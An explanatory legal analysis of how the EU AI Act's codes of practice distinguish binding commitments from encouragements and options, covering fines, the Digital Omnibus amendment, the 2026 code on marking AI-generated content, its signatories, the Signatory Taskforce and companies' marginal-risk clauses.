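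Under the guidelines, the Commission expects a provider that has not signed the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. The provider may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office will know less about how the provider works. None of this is a penalty for refusing to sign. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) likewise states that not signing the Content-Marking Code is not in itself non-compliance, and that any enforcement would concern the duties in the Act.

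Signing a code can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account commitments "made" in a code, but does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. The Commission's guidelines are narrower. Under them, it "may" treat commitments that a company has "implemented" as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances. A company that signed but did nothing further would probably not get a reduction on that basis. It might even be fined more than a non-signatory, since signing would make it harder to claim that it did not know what the Commission expected, but neither Article 101 nor the guidelines state this.

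The fining rules mention commitments but not encouragements, such as the recommendation that companies publish a summary of their copyright policy. A company that publishes this summary could still ask the Commission to consider its openness when judging the gravity of an infringement or the proportionality of a fine, but the Commission would not have to give it credit.

### "Approval" and "general validity"

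Article 53(4) refers to an "approved" code, but until July 2026 it was unclear what counted as approval. The original Article 56(6), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, contained two procedures. The AI Office and the Board assessed a code's adequacy, and the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU.

Only the procedure for implementing acts used the verb "approve", so Article 53(4), read literally, might have meant that signatories could not rely on the GPAI Code until the Commission had adopted such an act, which it never did. An earlier version of the Commission's answers to common questions supported this reading by linking approval through an implementing act to the use of the Code to show compliance. But in its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission treated an adequacy assessment as sufficient.

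Good arguments supported the view in the guidelines. Under EU data protection law, a supervisory authority similarly approves a code of conduct, and the Commission may then decide separately to give it general validity. A code that only helps to show compliance also needs less formality than one with wider effects.

It was never settled what those wider effects would have been. The Act did not give a generally valid code a different legal nature, so it would presumably have remained a means of showing compliance. But "general validity" must have added something. On the most far-reaching interpretation, all providers, whether or not they had signed, could have shown compliance only through the code and not through alternative adequate means. A company that had refused to sign would then have had to meet the Code's 14-day limit for answering downstream companies, or at least could not have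 defended a slower system. The encouragements would still have been voluntary, because general validity would have extended the Code to more companies without changing its wording.

The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the AI Act, ended most of this debate on 27 July 2026 by removing the second procedure, and general validity with it. Recital 41, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the regulation, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explains that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity, so they do not strictly need an implementing act. It adds that providers should be able to rely on a code assessed as adequate.

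The amendment leaves the word "approved" in Articles 53(4) and 55(2), although no article now provides for a separate approval. Recital 41 also cites Article 54(2) where it apparently means Article 55(2), since Article 54 is about the EU representatives of foreign providers. Neither slip should cause much trouble, because the recital makes clear that the test is adequacy.

The Commission retains some power to replace a code with binding rules. Under paragraph 9 of the amended Article 56, it may still lay down common rules if a code is missing or inadequate, and Article 50 now gives it a similar power for codes on AI-generated content. The Commission and the Board assessed the adequacy of the Content-Marking Code shortly before the amendment. The law firm Morais Leitão dates the Commission's opinion to 8 July 2026 and the Board's assessment to 9 July.

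### A worked example

Suppose a company has signed the Transparency chapter and released a new model that has neither systemic risk nor an open-source licence. Its worldwide turnover is €2 billion, so it can be fined up to €60 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code, contains the relevant measures.

**(a) It does not publish its model documentation.** The company has broken neither the Code nor the Act, so the AI Office could not fine it for keeping the documents private. Measure 1.2 only encourages it to consider publication, and Article 53 requires it to provide documentation to the AI Office on request and information to downstream providers, not to the public.

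Under the same measure, the company must still put contact details on its website so that the AI Office and downstream companies can request information, and the Act requires it to publish a summary of its training content. If it falsely told the AI Office, in reply to a formal request, that it had published the documentation, the Commission could fine it for supplying incorrect information, even though publication was voluntary.

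The answer could differ for an open-source model, whose provider is exempt from the documentation duties only if it publishes the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. The European Commission adds in its guidelines that the information on use should cover at least the model's input and output types, capabilities and limitations. A provider that withheld this information could lose the exemption and would then have to prepare the full documentation.

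**(b) It misses the 14-day limit.** A firm building a medical chatbot on the model asks about the model's known limitations, and the company replies after 30 days. Measure 1.2 requires an answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after the request, "save for exceptional circumstances". The limit applies only if the firm needs the information to integrate the model or to meet its own duties under the Act, and the company may protect its trade secrets. If the request qualifies and nothing exceptional caused the delay, the company has broken its commitment.

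A company that replies after 30 days has not necessarily infringed the Act, because Article 53 requires providers to make the information available but does not set a number of days. The AI Office could ask the company to explain the delay and improve its procedures. To support a fine, the Commission would have to show that the delay amounted to a failure to make the information available, which would be difficult if the reply was complete and the delay did little harm. This would be much easier to show if the company never replied.

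The chatbot firm can complain to the AI Office under Article 89. It must give reasons for alleging an infringement of the Act, so it cannot rely on the Code's deadline alone. It could cite the deadline as evidence, since the company had agreed that 14 days was normally enough. A company that had not signed the Code would not have broken a promise, but it might have to explain in its gap analysis why its slower procedure was adequate.

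**(c) It has no documentation.** The company has broken Measure 1.1 and also infringed Article 53. Signing the code does not protect it, and the Commission can fine it up to €60 million if the failure was intentional or negligent. Failing to produce the documents after a formal request from the AI Office would be a separate ground for a fine. The company could point to other commitments it had carried out, but the Commission would not have to reduce the fine because of them.

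The result would be different if the company had left the Model Documentation Form blank but recorded the same information elsewhere, or if the model were an older one still in its grace period.

### Ways an encouragement could gain force

An encouragement has no legal force at first, but it may acquire some through its connection with other rules. At least one encouragement has already become a commitment, though only between drafts of the Code. The Commission has also announced that it may consider a company's use of technical standards, which gives one encouragement some indirect weight. The other ways an encouragement could gain force depend on legal argument or private agreements.

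#### As evidence of the state of the art

"State of the art" means the best methods currently available, and the Act uses the phrase as a legal test. Article 53 requires a provider's copyright policy to identify and respect refusals of AI training, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The Code also uses the phrase, for example when signatories commit to a state-of-the-art framework for managing systemic risk. The test becomes stricter as methods improve, even if its wording stays the same.

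The Copyright chapter encourages signatories to join certain talks. Suppose those talks produced a reliable format for marking pictures, and most large developers built crawlers to read it. A provider that ignored the format would then struggle to argue that it was using state-of-the-art technology. The Commission could also argue that a non-signatory ignoring the format fell short of the state of the art, because that test is in the Act. Its argument would rely on industry practice, and the encouragement would have helped only by bringing the format about.

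A similar argument applies to record-keeping, where Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards. The European Commission stated in its guidelines that, when assessing compliance, the AI Office may consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards, including for cybersecurity, accountability and governance. A provider that follows such standards can therefore expect some credit. The guidelines do not treat not following a standard as a fault, and a provider with well-kept records could reasonably object if the Office did.

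The argument does not work for every encouragement. Publishing documentation, for example, is a policy choice rather than a technology, so even if every other provider published theirs, the Commission would have no obvious basis under the state-of-the-art test for requiring the last one to do the same.

#### Through purposive interpretation

A lawyer would have only a weak argument that providers must publish some information because the Act aims at transparency and the Code recommends publication. EU courts do interpret a law in light of its purpose and context as well as its wording. But Measure 1.2 uses "will" for giving information to downstream providers and "encouraged" for informing the public, and a court would probably conclude that the drafters chose the difference deliberately.

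In the third recital of the Transparency chapter, signatories recognise that they may need to take market and technological developments into account when they provide information, but "without exceeding the Commitments" in the chapter. The AI Office could use this recital to object to an answer that was technically complete but had become useless to a downstream company, but not to add a duty to publish. Purpose therefore matters more in interpreting vaguely worded commitments than encouragements, and more in the Safety and Security chapter, whose recital on interpretation contains no such limit.

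#### Through the courts' duty to consider soft law

The leading case on non-binding EU texts is Grimaldi (Case C-322/88), which the Court of Justice decided in 1989. A worker in Belgium wanted compensation for a disease of the hand and relied on Commission recommendations about occupational diseases. The Court held that the recommendations gave him no enforceable rights, but that national courts must take recommendations into consideration when they decide cases, particularly where the recommendations help to interpret national measures that implement them or where they are designed to supplement binding EU rules.

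Courts should arguably treat codes of practice in the same way, because the Act provides for them, the Commission assesses them, and they are meant to supplement binding duties. But the judgment concerned recommendations that the Commission itself had adopted, whereas independent experts wrote the GPAI Code and the Commission only found it adequate. A court might accept that this finding gives the Code a place in EU law without treating each sentence as if the Commission had written it.

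Even if a court applied Grimaldi, its duty to take the text into consideration would not turn "encouraged" into "will". The judgment also addresses national courts, which have a small role here because the Commission enforces the duties on general-purpose models and the Court of Justice reviews its fines. National judges are more likely to encounter the Code in private disputes, such as a photographer's lawsuit over AI training. The Copyright chapter states that its measures do not affect compliance with copyright law, so whether a provider followed an encouragement would not decide that lawsuit.

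#### Through contracts

A company can turn an encouragement into a binding duty by writing it into a contract. The firm with the medical chatbot might agree to buy access to a model only if the provider publishes its documentation and keeps it up to date. If the provider stopped, the firm could sue for breach of contract or end the agreement. The AI Office would not be involved, and other customers could not normally enforce the clause.

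This requires no new legal theory, but the customer needs bargaining power. A government or a large bank might obtain such a clause, while a start-up that accepts a provider's standard terms probably could not. Commercial contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know how often companies have done this. A contractual duty may also last longer than a commitment in a code, because a party to a contract is normally bound until the contract ends, while companies can withdraw their signatures from the Content-Marking Code by letter.

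#### By order of the Commission

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request measures from a provider, including steps to reduce risk. It can fine a provider that ignores the request. If a provider offers to take certain steps during talks about a serious systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. An optional example in Measure 5.1 of the Safety and Security chapter, such as releasing a model to vetted users first, could therefore become compulsory for a particular company.

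An order of this kind must serve the duties in the Act, so the Commission is unlikely to use one to enforce the five encouragements. It could order a company to prepare missing documentation, but would struggle to justify ordering the company to publish it.

#### By promotion at review

The most direct way to give force to an encouragement is to rewrite it as a commitment. While drafting the GPAI Code, the experts did this with the recommendation on risk culture. They also turned the commitment on the copyright summary into an encouragement. Neither change altered what any company had signed, because signing began only after the final text appeared.

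The European Commission has promised that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records that the Commission's adequacy opinion also left room for changes. A review could turn an encouragement that had worked well into a commitment. However, a company's signature on the 2025 text is weak evidence that it has agreed to a stricter one, so the AI Office would have a stronger basis for holding signatories to the new commitment if it asked them to accept it.

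### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the GPAI Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said this was because the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He also said he shared other businesses' concerns about "over-reach", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*. Providers had made a similar complaint about the second draft, specifically about the publication of Model Reports.

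In its answers to common questions, the European Commission describes the Code as a way to meet existing duties under the AI Act "without exceeding its scope or imposing additional burdens". No measure in the Code creates a new legal duty, but it is less clear that every measure stays within the existing ones.

The 14-day limit can be read as specifying a duty already in the Act, because a duty to make information available has little value if the provider can take a year. That reading is harder to defend for the rule in Measure 1.1 that signatories must keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after a model's release. Article 53 sets no such period for providers. Article 54 sets a ten-year period, but for the EU representatives of foreign companies, so a European provider that signs the Code accepts something the Act does not expressly require.

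Article 56(2) instructs the authorities to aim for codes that cover "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, which implies that a code may contain more. This weakens the claim that the drafters had no right to include additional steps. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's assurance that the Code contains no such steps, and it does not allow the Commission to fine a company for omitting a step that the Act does not require.

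For the encouragements, the optional label answers most of the objection. The recommendation to consider publishing documentation goes beyond Article 53, but a signatory may decline it without losing anything. The drafters can use such labels to include a useful step without claiming that the law requires it. The labels do not settle the complaint about the measures worded "will", which were more likely Kaplan's concern. A signatory must accept every applicable measure in a chapter, including any that exceed the Act.

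A company that dislikes these measures need not sign the Code, but the Commission will still compare its methods with the Code in a gap analysis. If a measure only spells out what the Act requires, the company must show that its own method is equally good. If the measure goes further than the Act, the company should be able to reply that it needs no equivalent. Meta's objection could therefore serve as a defence, provided that Meta identified the measures and explained why each exceeded the law.

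It is also slightly unclear whether the gap analysis should cover encouragements. The guidelines call for a comparison with "the measures set out by a code", and all five encouragements are in numbered measures. Expecting a non-signatory to justify omitting a step that signatories may also omit would be odd, and the Commission would probably not insist on it. The guidelines could remove the doubt by excluding optional passages from the comparison.

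Some members of the European Parliament made the opposite complaint. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, a report by an association of privacy professionals, describes their allegation that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of public transparency provisions and a weakening of the rules on risk. One of them, the German member Axel Voss, wrote that the group still considered the Code narrower than the Act and a source of legal uncertainty. Adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If the members are right that a particular measure is weaker than the article it implements, a company that met the measure could still be fined under the article, though the Commission would have to explain why it had found the Code adequate.

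## How did the 2026 code on AI-generated content separate required, encouraged and optional measures?

The six independent experts who drafted the Content-Marking Code defined "will", "encouraged" and "may", and put the word "optional" in the headings of several measures. This makes it easier for signatories to tell which passages they may decline than under the GPAI Code, where they have to work it out sentence by sentence. The experts also faced a problem that the GPAI Code's drafters did not, because model developers are often best placed to mark AI output, but Article 50 of the AI Act, which the Content-Marking Code helps companies to meet, applies to AI systems and their users.

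### The duties in Article 50

An AI system is a product that people can use, such as a chatbot or a photo editor, and it contains one or more models that generate text, pictures or sound. Under Article 50(2), the provider of a system must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make sure that others can detect the content as artificial. The provider's methods must be effective, reliable, robust against changes to the content, and interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools). The provider has to meet these four requirements only "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

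Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system, to disclose deepfakes. These are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough.

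If a start-up sells a photo app that runs on another company's image model, the start-up must mark the pictures, and an advertising agency that makes a deepfake with the app must label it. The model's developer has neither duty in that role. The Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, published on 20 July 2026, support this reading. According to a summary by the law firm Reed Smith (2026), open-source models that are not themselves complete systems fall outside the article. A company such as Google or OpenAI, which also sells products based on its own models, has the marking duty for those products.

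The duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply with the marking rules. Market surveillance authorities in the member states monitor compliance.

### Three grades of wording

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the three words just before the first commitment. Neither earlier draft defined them in the part for providers.

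| Word | Definition in the code | Example from the part for providers |
|---|---|---|
| "will" | "mandatory measures under the Code", which a signatory must meet to comply with Article 50 and which authorities monitor | Offering a tool that detects the company's marks |
| "encouraged" | "not legally required" and "purely voluntary, but are nevertheless recommended" | Recording the provider's name and the time of creation in a file |
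| "may" | "purely voluntary", or giving "flexibility on how to implement" a measure | Keeping fingerprints of pictures; choosing the form of the detection tool |

The definition of "will" somewhat overstates the legal position. Read literally, it means that a signatory infringes Article 50 if it breaks any measure that uses the word. But a code cannot add duties to the Act, and companies that have not signed can comply in other ways. Even a signatory may replace the prescribed marks with another technique if it can prove that the technique performs at least as well. The experts probably meant that signatories normally show compliance by following these measures. An authority could still quote the definition against a signatory that did not follow them.

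The code uses "may" in two ways. A signatory may keep fingerprints of its pictures, and if it decides not to, it does not have to do anything else instead. It may also publish its detection tool as a technical specification, as software or as an online service, but it has to choose at least one. A company planning its work therefore needs to check whether each "may" lets it skip the step without replacing it.

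The headings are a useful but incomplete guide to what is required, encouraged or optional. In the part for providers, five measures and one sub-measure have "(optional)" in their titles, but required measures also contain encouragements, and some optional measures set firm conditions. For example, a company that chooses to log its system's output "will" limit the logs to that output, give users control over them and delete them securely once they have served their purpose.

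The code's wording blurs the line between required and voluntary measures in a few places. For example, it only encourages companies to provide material that helps people understand marks and detection tools, yet the same measure "will be implemented in a proportionate manner". This presumably means that a company that chooses to help may match its efforts to its size. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a page of answers to common questions, describes the code as clearly differentiating mandatory from voluntary measures. That is largely true, and certainly truer than it would be of the GPAI Code.

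### Four techniques through three versions

Signatories that provide AI systems must mark most content with both digitally signed metadata (information stored with a file) and a watermark (a pattern in the content that software can recover but people cannot perceive). Taking a screenshot usually removes the metadata, but a good watermark survives. The code requires both because no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements, according to Tech Policy Press. A chatbot's answer cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) does not need a watermark.

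The experts also considered four techniques that could make this system cheaper, easier to use or harder to evade:

- **Marking at the level of the model.** The developer builds watermarking into the way a model produces its output, so that products using the model can inherit the mark. Otherwise the maker of each product has to add one afterwards.
- **Fingerprinting and logging.** The provider keeps a record of what its system has produced and compares later content with it. A fingerprint is a condensed description of a picture or recording that still matches after small changes, while a log is a word-for-word copy, usually of text.
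- **A publicly readable watermark.** Anyone can read this mark, which shows which company's detection tool to use. Without it, a journalist with a suspicious picture may have to try one tool after another.
- **Forensic detection.** Software looks for traces that AI generation leaves in the content, so it can work even if somebody has removed the marks.

*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) required three of these techniques in some form. The public watermark became a requirement in the second draft and an option in the final text.

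| Technique | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final code, June 2026 | Main reason for optional status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking at model level | "Will", for companies supplying models to others | Encouraged | Encouraged | Article 50 does not bind model providers as such |
| Fingerprinting and logging | "Will", where necessary to make up for weak marks | "May" | "May", and not sufficient alone | Privacy, cost and difficulty at large scale |
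| Publicly readable watermark | No separate requirement; shared detection tools, or access details in the output | "Will", for audio, images and video | One of four ways to meet a required result | No established standard for interoperable watermark detection |
| Forensic detection | "Will", for providers of models that others can build on | "May" | "May", with access limited to experts if the provider wishes | Immature technology |

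Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) gave the legal reason in the introduction to the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, writing that elements going beyond the Act's obligations "have been transformed into voluntary measures". They did not list these elements, but marking by model providers clearly fits the description. Agence Europe's *European Commission eases transparency obligations for AI model providers in its second* presented relief for model providers as the main news. Several other requirements were softened in the same way between December and June. The December draft would have required providers to build a visible-label function into their products and switch it on by default, supply training materials, and invest in research as their resources allowed. The final code only encourages them to offer the label function, support public understanding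 and invest in research.

The code dropped one proposal for model providers entirely. The first draft committed companies releasing open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, to encoding a mark in the parameters during training. Besides its legal weakness, this proposal had a technical one. The draft's glossary described the security of such a mark as "inherently limited", because anyone who downloads the model also receives the watermarking key, at least implicitly.

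The Act does apply to the system providers that would carry out fingerprinting. From March onwards the experts instead cited privacy, security, cost and the difficulty of doing it at scale. A popular chatbot produces an enormous amount of text, much of it in reply to personal questions, and a log would contain that text word for word.

The public watermark had the least direct path. In March the experts wanted signatories to add it alongside the secure watermark, even though they acknowledged that it could offer no security guarantees. The final code instead requires signatories to make their watermark detection interoperable by 2 February 2027, using at least one of four solutions:

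1. A standard access method that sends queries to the right company's tool.
2. A public "signpost" in the content, which can be a publicly readable watermark.
3. A detection tool shared by a group of signatories and open to others.
4. Another solution that works comparably well.

The experts said that interoperability standards and best practices did not yet exist, except for signed metadata. Committing every company to the signpost might have locked in the wrong design. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the versions, describes the public watermark as softened but the duty of interoperability as hardened. Both descriptions are right, because companies can now choose the method but have a deadline for achieving interoperability.

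The final code does not require forensic detection tools because they were "not deemed mature enough" to meet the requirements in Article 50(2). A company that offers one must make its best efforts to keep it in line with the state of the art and must present the results clearly. It may restrict access to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, until better tools exist.

### Legal limits and immature technology

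Marking by model providers is optional because the Act does not require it of them, and better watermarks will not change that. If the experts or their successors turned the encouragement into a commitment for every signatory that supplies models, they would meet the same objection as in December 2025, which only lawmakers could remove.

Forensic detection is optional because the available tools are not good enough. Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art, so a reliable and affordable detector could become part of what the law requires of system providers. The AI Office plans to review the code at least every two years, and it would make sense to test then whether forensic tools have reached that point.

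Signatories have committed to implementing new interoperability standards "in a timely manner as they emerge", where this is feasible and their systems need it, so they need not wait for a review. The code has no such mechanism for forensic detection. When better tools appear, a company may no longer reserve forensic results for experts, but it may still decide not to offer forensic detection.

Fingerprinting fits partly into both groups. Cheaper storage and better matching would weaken the case for leaving it optional, but a record of what people have made with an AI system would still be sensitive.

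The code's section for deployers also stays within a legal limit by encouraging a measure rather than requiring it. Labels must show the letters "AI", and the code encourages deployers to add whether the content was generated or modified. In user tests in several member states, labels with an explicit word such as "modified" did significantly better for noticeability and clarity, and the EU offers free icons that include the words. But Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose only that content has been "artificially generated or manipulated", without specifying which.

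Developers that sell only models can sign the code voluntarily, and its commitments and measures then apply to their models "as appropriate". A developer that signed would probably have to mark its models' output, since marking is the first commitment, even though the code only encourages watermarking at model level. The words "as appropriate" leave some doubt about how far this obligation extends. For these companies, the decision to sign may matter more than whether a particular measure is worded with "will" or "encouraged".

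### Do the recommendations bring back what the Act left out?

A model developer could complain that the experts removed its duties in name only, and the drafting history gives the complaint some support. Under the December 2025 draft, model providers "will provide" detection tools for their models' output before putting a model on the market. Under the final code they "are encouraged to provide" them, and the rest of the phrase is almost identical. The developer might also fear that customers will treat the recommendation as a minimum, so that it would lose sales by declining, even though it would face no penalty.

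The European Commission says that this code, like the GPAI Code, imposes no obligations beyond the Act, and the definition of "encouraged" supports this for this passage. The experts also had a reason to raise model-level marking, since Recital 133 of the Act mentions it as a way to help downstream providers comply.

Most of the commercial pressure would exist without the code. The start-up with the photo app must mark its pictures, so it will prefer a model that marks them automatically. The code lets it rely on the developer's marks and test results, although the start-up remains responsible if they are inadequate. One developer can also do this work once for hundreds of customers. The complaint would be stronger if an authority treated a developer's refusal to mark at model level as evidence against it, but nothing in the code supports that.

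The start-up has at least as much reason to make the opposite complaint, because it carries the legal duty but may have little control over the model. It can add a watermark to a finished picture fairly easily, but text is harder because many watermarking methods work by influencing which words the model chooses. If the developer does not adopt the encouraged measure, the start-up has to buy another company's solution, build a weaker one or change its supplier.

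### Does optional detection leave gaps?

Somebody who wants to deceive people will try to remove the marks, so critics can fault the final text for making optional the two techniques that could still identify the content. Text is especially vulnerable. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide as EU transparency rules* (2026) notes that paraphrasing a passage, running it through another model or retyping it can remove a watermark. A journalist who then checks the passage with the official detection tool will find nothing, and may wrongly conclude that a person wrote it.

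The required marks must themselves be hard to remove, which narrows the gap between required and optional measures. Under Measure 3.3, signatories must make their marking and detection robust to cropping, compression, screenshots, paraphrasing, and printing and scanning, as far as the state of the art allows. They must also test them against deliberate attacks. The code's quality requirements apply to all of a company's techniques together, so a company with a weak watermark must improve it or compensate in another way the code permits, such as by adding optional fingerprinting.

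A duty to provide forensic detection could also do harm. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated and have lost their marks. A tool that caught 70 of these and wrongly flagged 2% of the 900 genuine pictures would give 88 warnings, of which 18, or about one in five, would be false. Experts may be able to use such a tool alongside other evidence, but members of the public could easily take a warning as proof.

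This reply works better for forensic detection than for fingerprinting. Fingerprinting is an established technique, and the December draft required it only where the marks were deficient. The experts could have kept that condition and added the privacy safeguards that now apply to companies that choose fingerprinting. Fingerprinting would not have helped with open-weight models that people run on their own computers, though, because the developer never sees the output. Forensic detection might eventually help with these models, so the code has good reason to encourage research on detection that works across many companies' systems.

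### Adequacy, signatories and announcements

The Commission and the AI Board found the code adequate in July 2026. Reed Smith calls it the only current EU-wide compliance tool with that status for these duties. As with the GPAI Code, signing does not create a presumption of compliance, although The Next Web reported that it did. According to the European Commission, different market surveillance authorities will individually assess methods other than the code's. A company that uses such methods may therefore face more work than under the GPAI Code, and could have to defend the same watermark in several countries.

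About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. By 18 November, the list kept by the European Commission (2026) had 266 signatories. Of these, 103 had signed the part for providers and 219 the part for deployers, including 56 that had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the part for providers, as has Meta, which had refused to sign the GPAI Code. xAI is not on the list. The clearer distinction between required and voluntary steps may have made this code easier to accept, but its much narrower subject may also have helped.

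Anthropic made the most detailed announcement in August. It signed as a provider of both models and systems, and promised that its Claude models launched in the EU from 2 August would support marking from the first day. The models' text carries a watermark, and supported image files carry signed metadata in an open format called C2PA. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* points out that audio and video are not marked because Claude does not natively generate either.

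Anthropic applies the marks worldwide, and also to output that other companies get through its API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A start-up building on Claude can therefore receive text that is already watermarked. The code encourages model providers to give this kind of help. In August, Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* reported that detection tools were still unpublished, so the start-up could not yet check the marks. Providing such a tool is a required measure for Anthropic's own products. Anthropic cautions that a mark shows only that content "may have been processed by Claude", since a person may have written the text and used Claude to edit it.

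Google and OpenAI had taken similar steps before the duties began. In May 2026 OpenAI started adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images and previewed a tool for checking them. On 24 July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) named Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as further partners and, according to PPC Land (2026), openly criticised the EU's rules in places. A single tool could in principle recognise output from all developers that use the same watermark, so this cooperation may help signatories meet the February 2027 interoperability deadline. It is hard to tell how much of the cooperation is due to the code, because Google developed SynthID before the code existed and both companies had a commercial interest in showing where pictures came from.

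## How is a code supplemented after it has been signed?

The text of the GPAI Code has not changed since July 2025, but companies that apply it now have much more material to read. The AI Office discusses the Code with signatories in a taskforce, the Commission has published a report on one of its commitments, and the drafters and outside organisations have written explanations and templates. None of this material adds a commitment, so signatories may decline to follow it, as they may with an encouragement, but it can show what the AI Office expects of them.

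### The Signatory Taskforce

In the Signatory Taskforce, companies that have signed the GPAI Code discuss with the AI Office how to apply it. The AI Office chairs the meetings. Joining is voluntary, and most signatories had joined by the launch, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) named OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members. The group is fairly small, since the European Commission lists only 21 signatories, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter. Meta cannot join because it has not signed.

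A handbook called the Vademecum contains the Taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members. The AI Office must convene at least one meeting a year and can call more on its own initiative or at the members' request. It held four between 30 January and 17 July 2026, shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

The Taskforce is advisory. According to Werner, members exchange views on applying the commitments, discuss new research and technology, and may comment on guidance documents. Their comments do not replace the AI Office's public consultations. The Taskforce therefore cannot amend the Code or settle what a measure means. Even if every member agreed that three weeks was a reasonable time to answer a downstream company, the limit in the Transparency chapter would still be 14 days.

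The AI Office's remarks at these meetings matter more, because the Office also supervises the companies attending. A company that hears how the Office interprets a measure can guess how the Office will enforce it. Recital 9 of the Safety and Security chapter concerns reading the chapter in line with the Office's guidance. It clearly covers published documents, but it is doubtful whether it covers remarks at a meeting. A signatory that disregarded such a remark would probably not break a commitment, but it would risk a dispute with the Office.

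### What the July 2026 meeting clarified

The fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered parts of the Safety and Security chapter and the Copyright chapter. Uuk (2026) summarised the AI Office's published account of the meeting for the Future of Life Institute in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" post-market monitoring, which means watching a model after its release. It gives examples of methods, so each signatory has to decide which ones suit its models. The AI Office explained that a company can include an analysis of how people use the model. Information about how people use the model and how it behaves during use complements the tests before release and helps at several stages of risk assessment.

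Suppose a company's tests show that a new model gives little help to someone planning a cyber-attack. Three months after release, the company notices that some users have connected the model to software tools that were not part of the tests, and are getting much more help from it. Under Measure 1.2, signatories use the results of their monitoring to decide whether to widen or deepen their assessment, or repeat it in full. Without data on use, the company might learn of the problem only after a serious incident.

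A signatory can now be fairly confident that the AI Office will accept usage analysis as part of its monitoring. The signatory still does not know whether it could leave this analysis out, how many conversations to examine, or how long to keep them. These details are hard to settle because conversations with a chatbot are often private and EU data protection law still applies. The explanation is also of little use for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

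On copyright, the AI Office went through paragraph 4 of Measure 1.3. Signatories commit to publishing information about the web-crawlers they use, how those crawlers treat robots.txt files, and what else they do to respect refusals of AI training. The measure also covers changes to this information and, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, signatories should give affected rightsholders a way to receive automatic notifications. All this was already in the Code, so the discussion was probably more a reminder than a clarification. It may still have had some effect, since companies now know that the Office is paying attention to the measure.

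### Marginal-risk clauses

The meeting also dealt with the harder problem of "marginal-risk" clauses, which some companies have in their safety frameworks. These frameworks set out how a company manages systemic risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk from models already available. Under a marginal-risk clause, a company reserves the right to relax its safeguards if competitors release unsafe models. OpenAI included such a clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. It said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

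The GPAI Code requires signatories to have a safety framework, but its provisions on acceptable risk do not mention competitors. Under Commitment 4, reproduced by Zacherl, a signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and uses them to decide whether to proceed with a model. Measure 1.1 requires the signatory to describe and justify these criteria in its framework. If the risks are not acceptable, it must add mitigations and assess the model again. A company could therefore argue that its criteria may take competitors' models into account.

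The argument has some force where an equally dangerous model is already free to download, because withholding a second one would protect hardly anyone. Commitment 6 of the Code reflects similar reasoning, exempting a model from the security measures if it is less capable than one that anyone can download. There is also a strategic argument that a company that always held back would lose customers and influence to less cautious ones.

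But the exemption in Commitment 6 also counts against the companies. It shows that the drafters could write an exception based on other companies' models when they wanted one, and they did not write one into Commitment 4. That commitment concerns the risks "stemming from the model", which a competitor's bad decision does not reduce. The rules on "similarly safe or safer" models also weaken the companies' case, since a competitor's unsafe model could not normally serve as the reference.

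Small additions to risk can also accumulate. Suppose five companies each release a model that gives an attacker a separate 2% chance of success. Each company can truthfully claim that its model adds no more than two percentage points to the risk, but the attacker's overall chance is nearly 10%. Each could also cite the other four to justify relaxing its safeguards.

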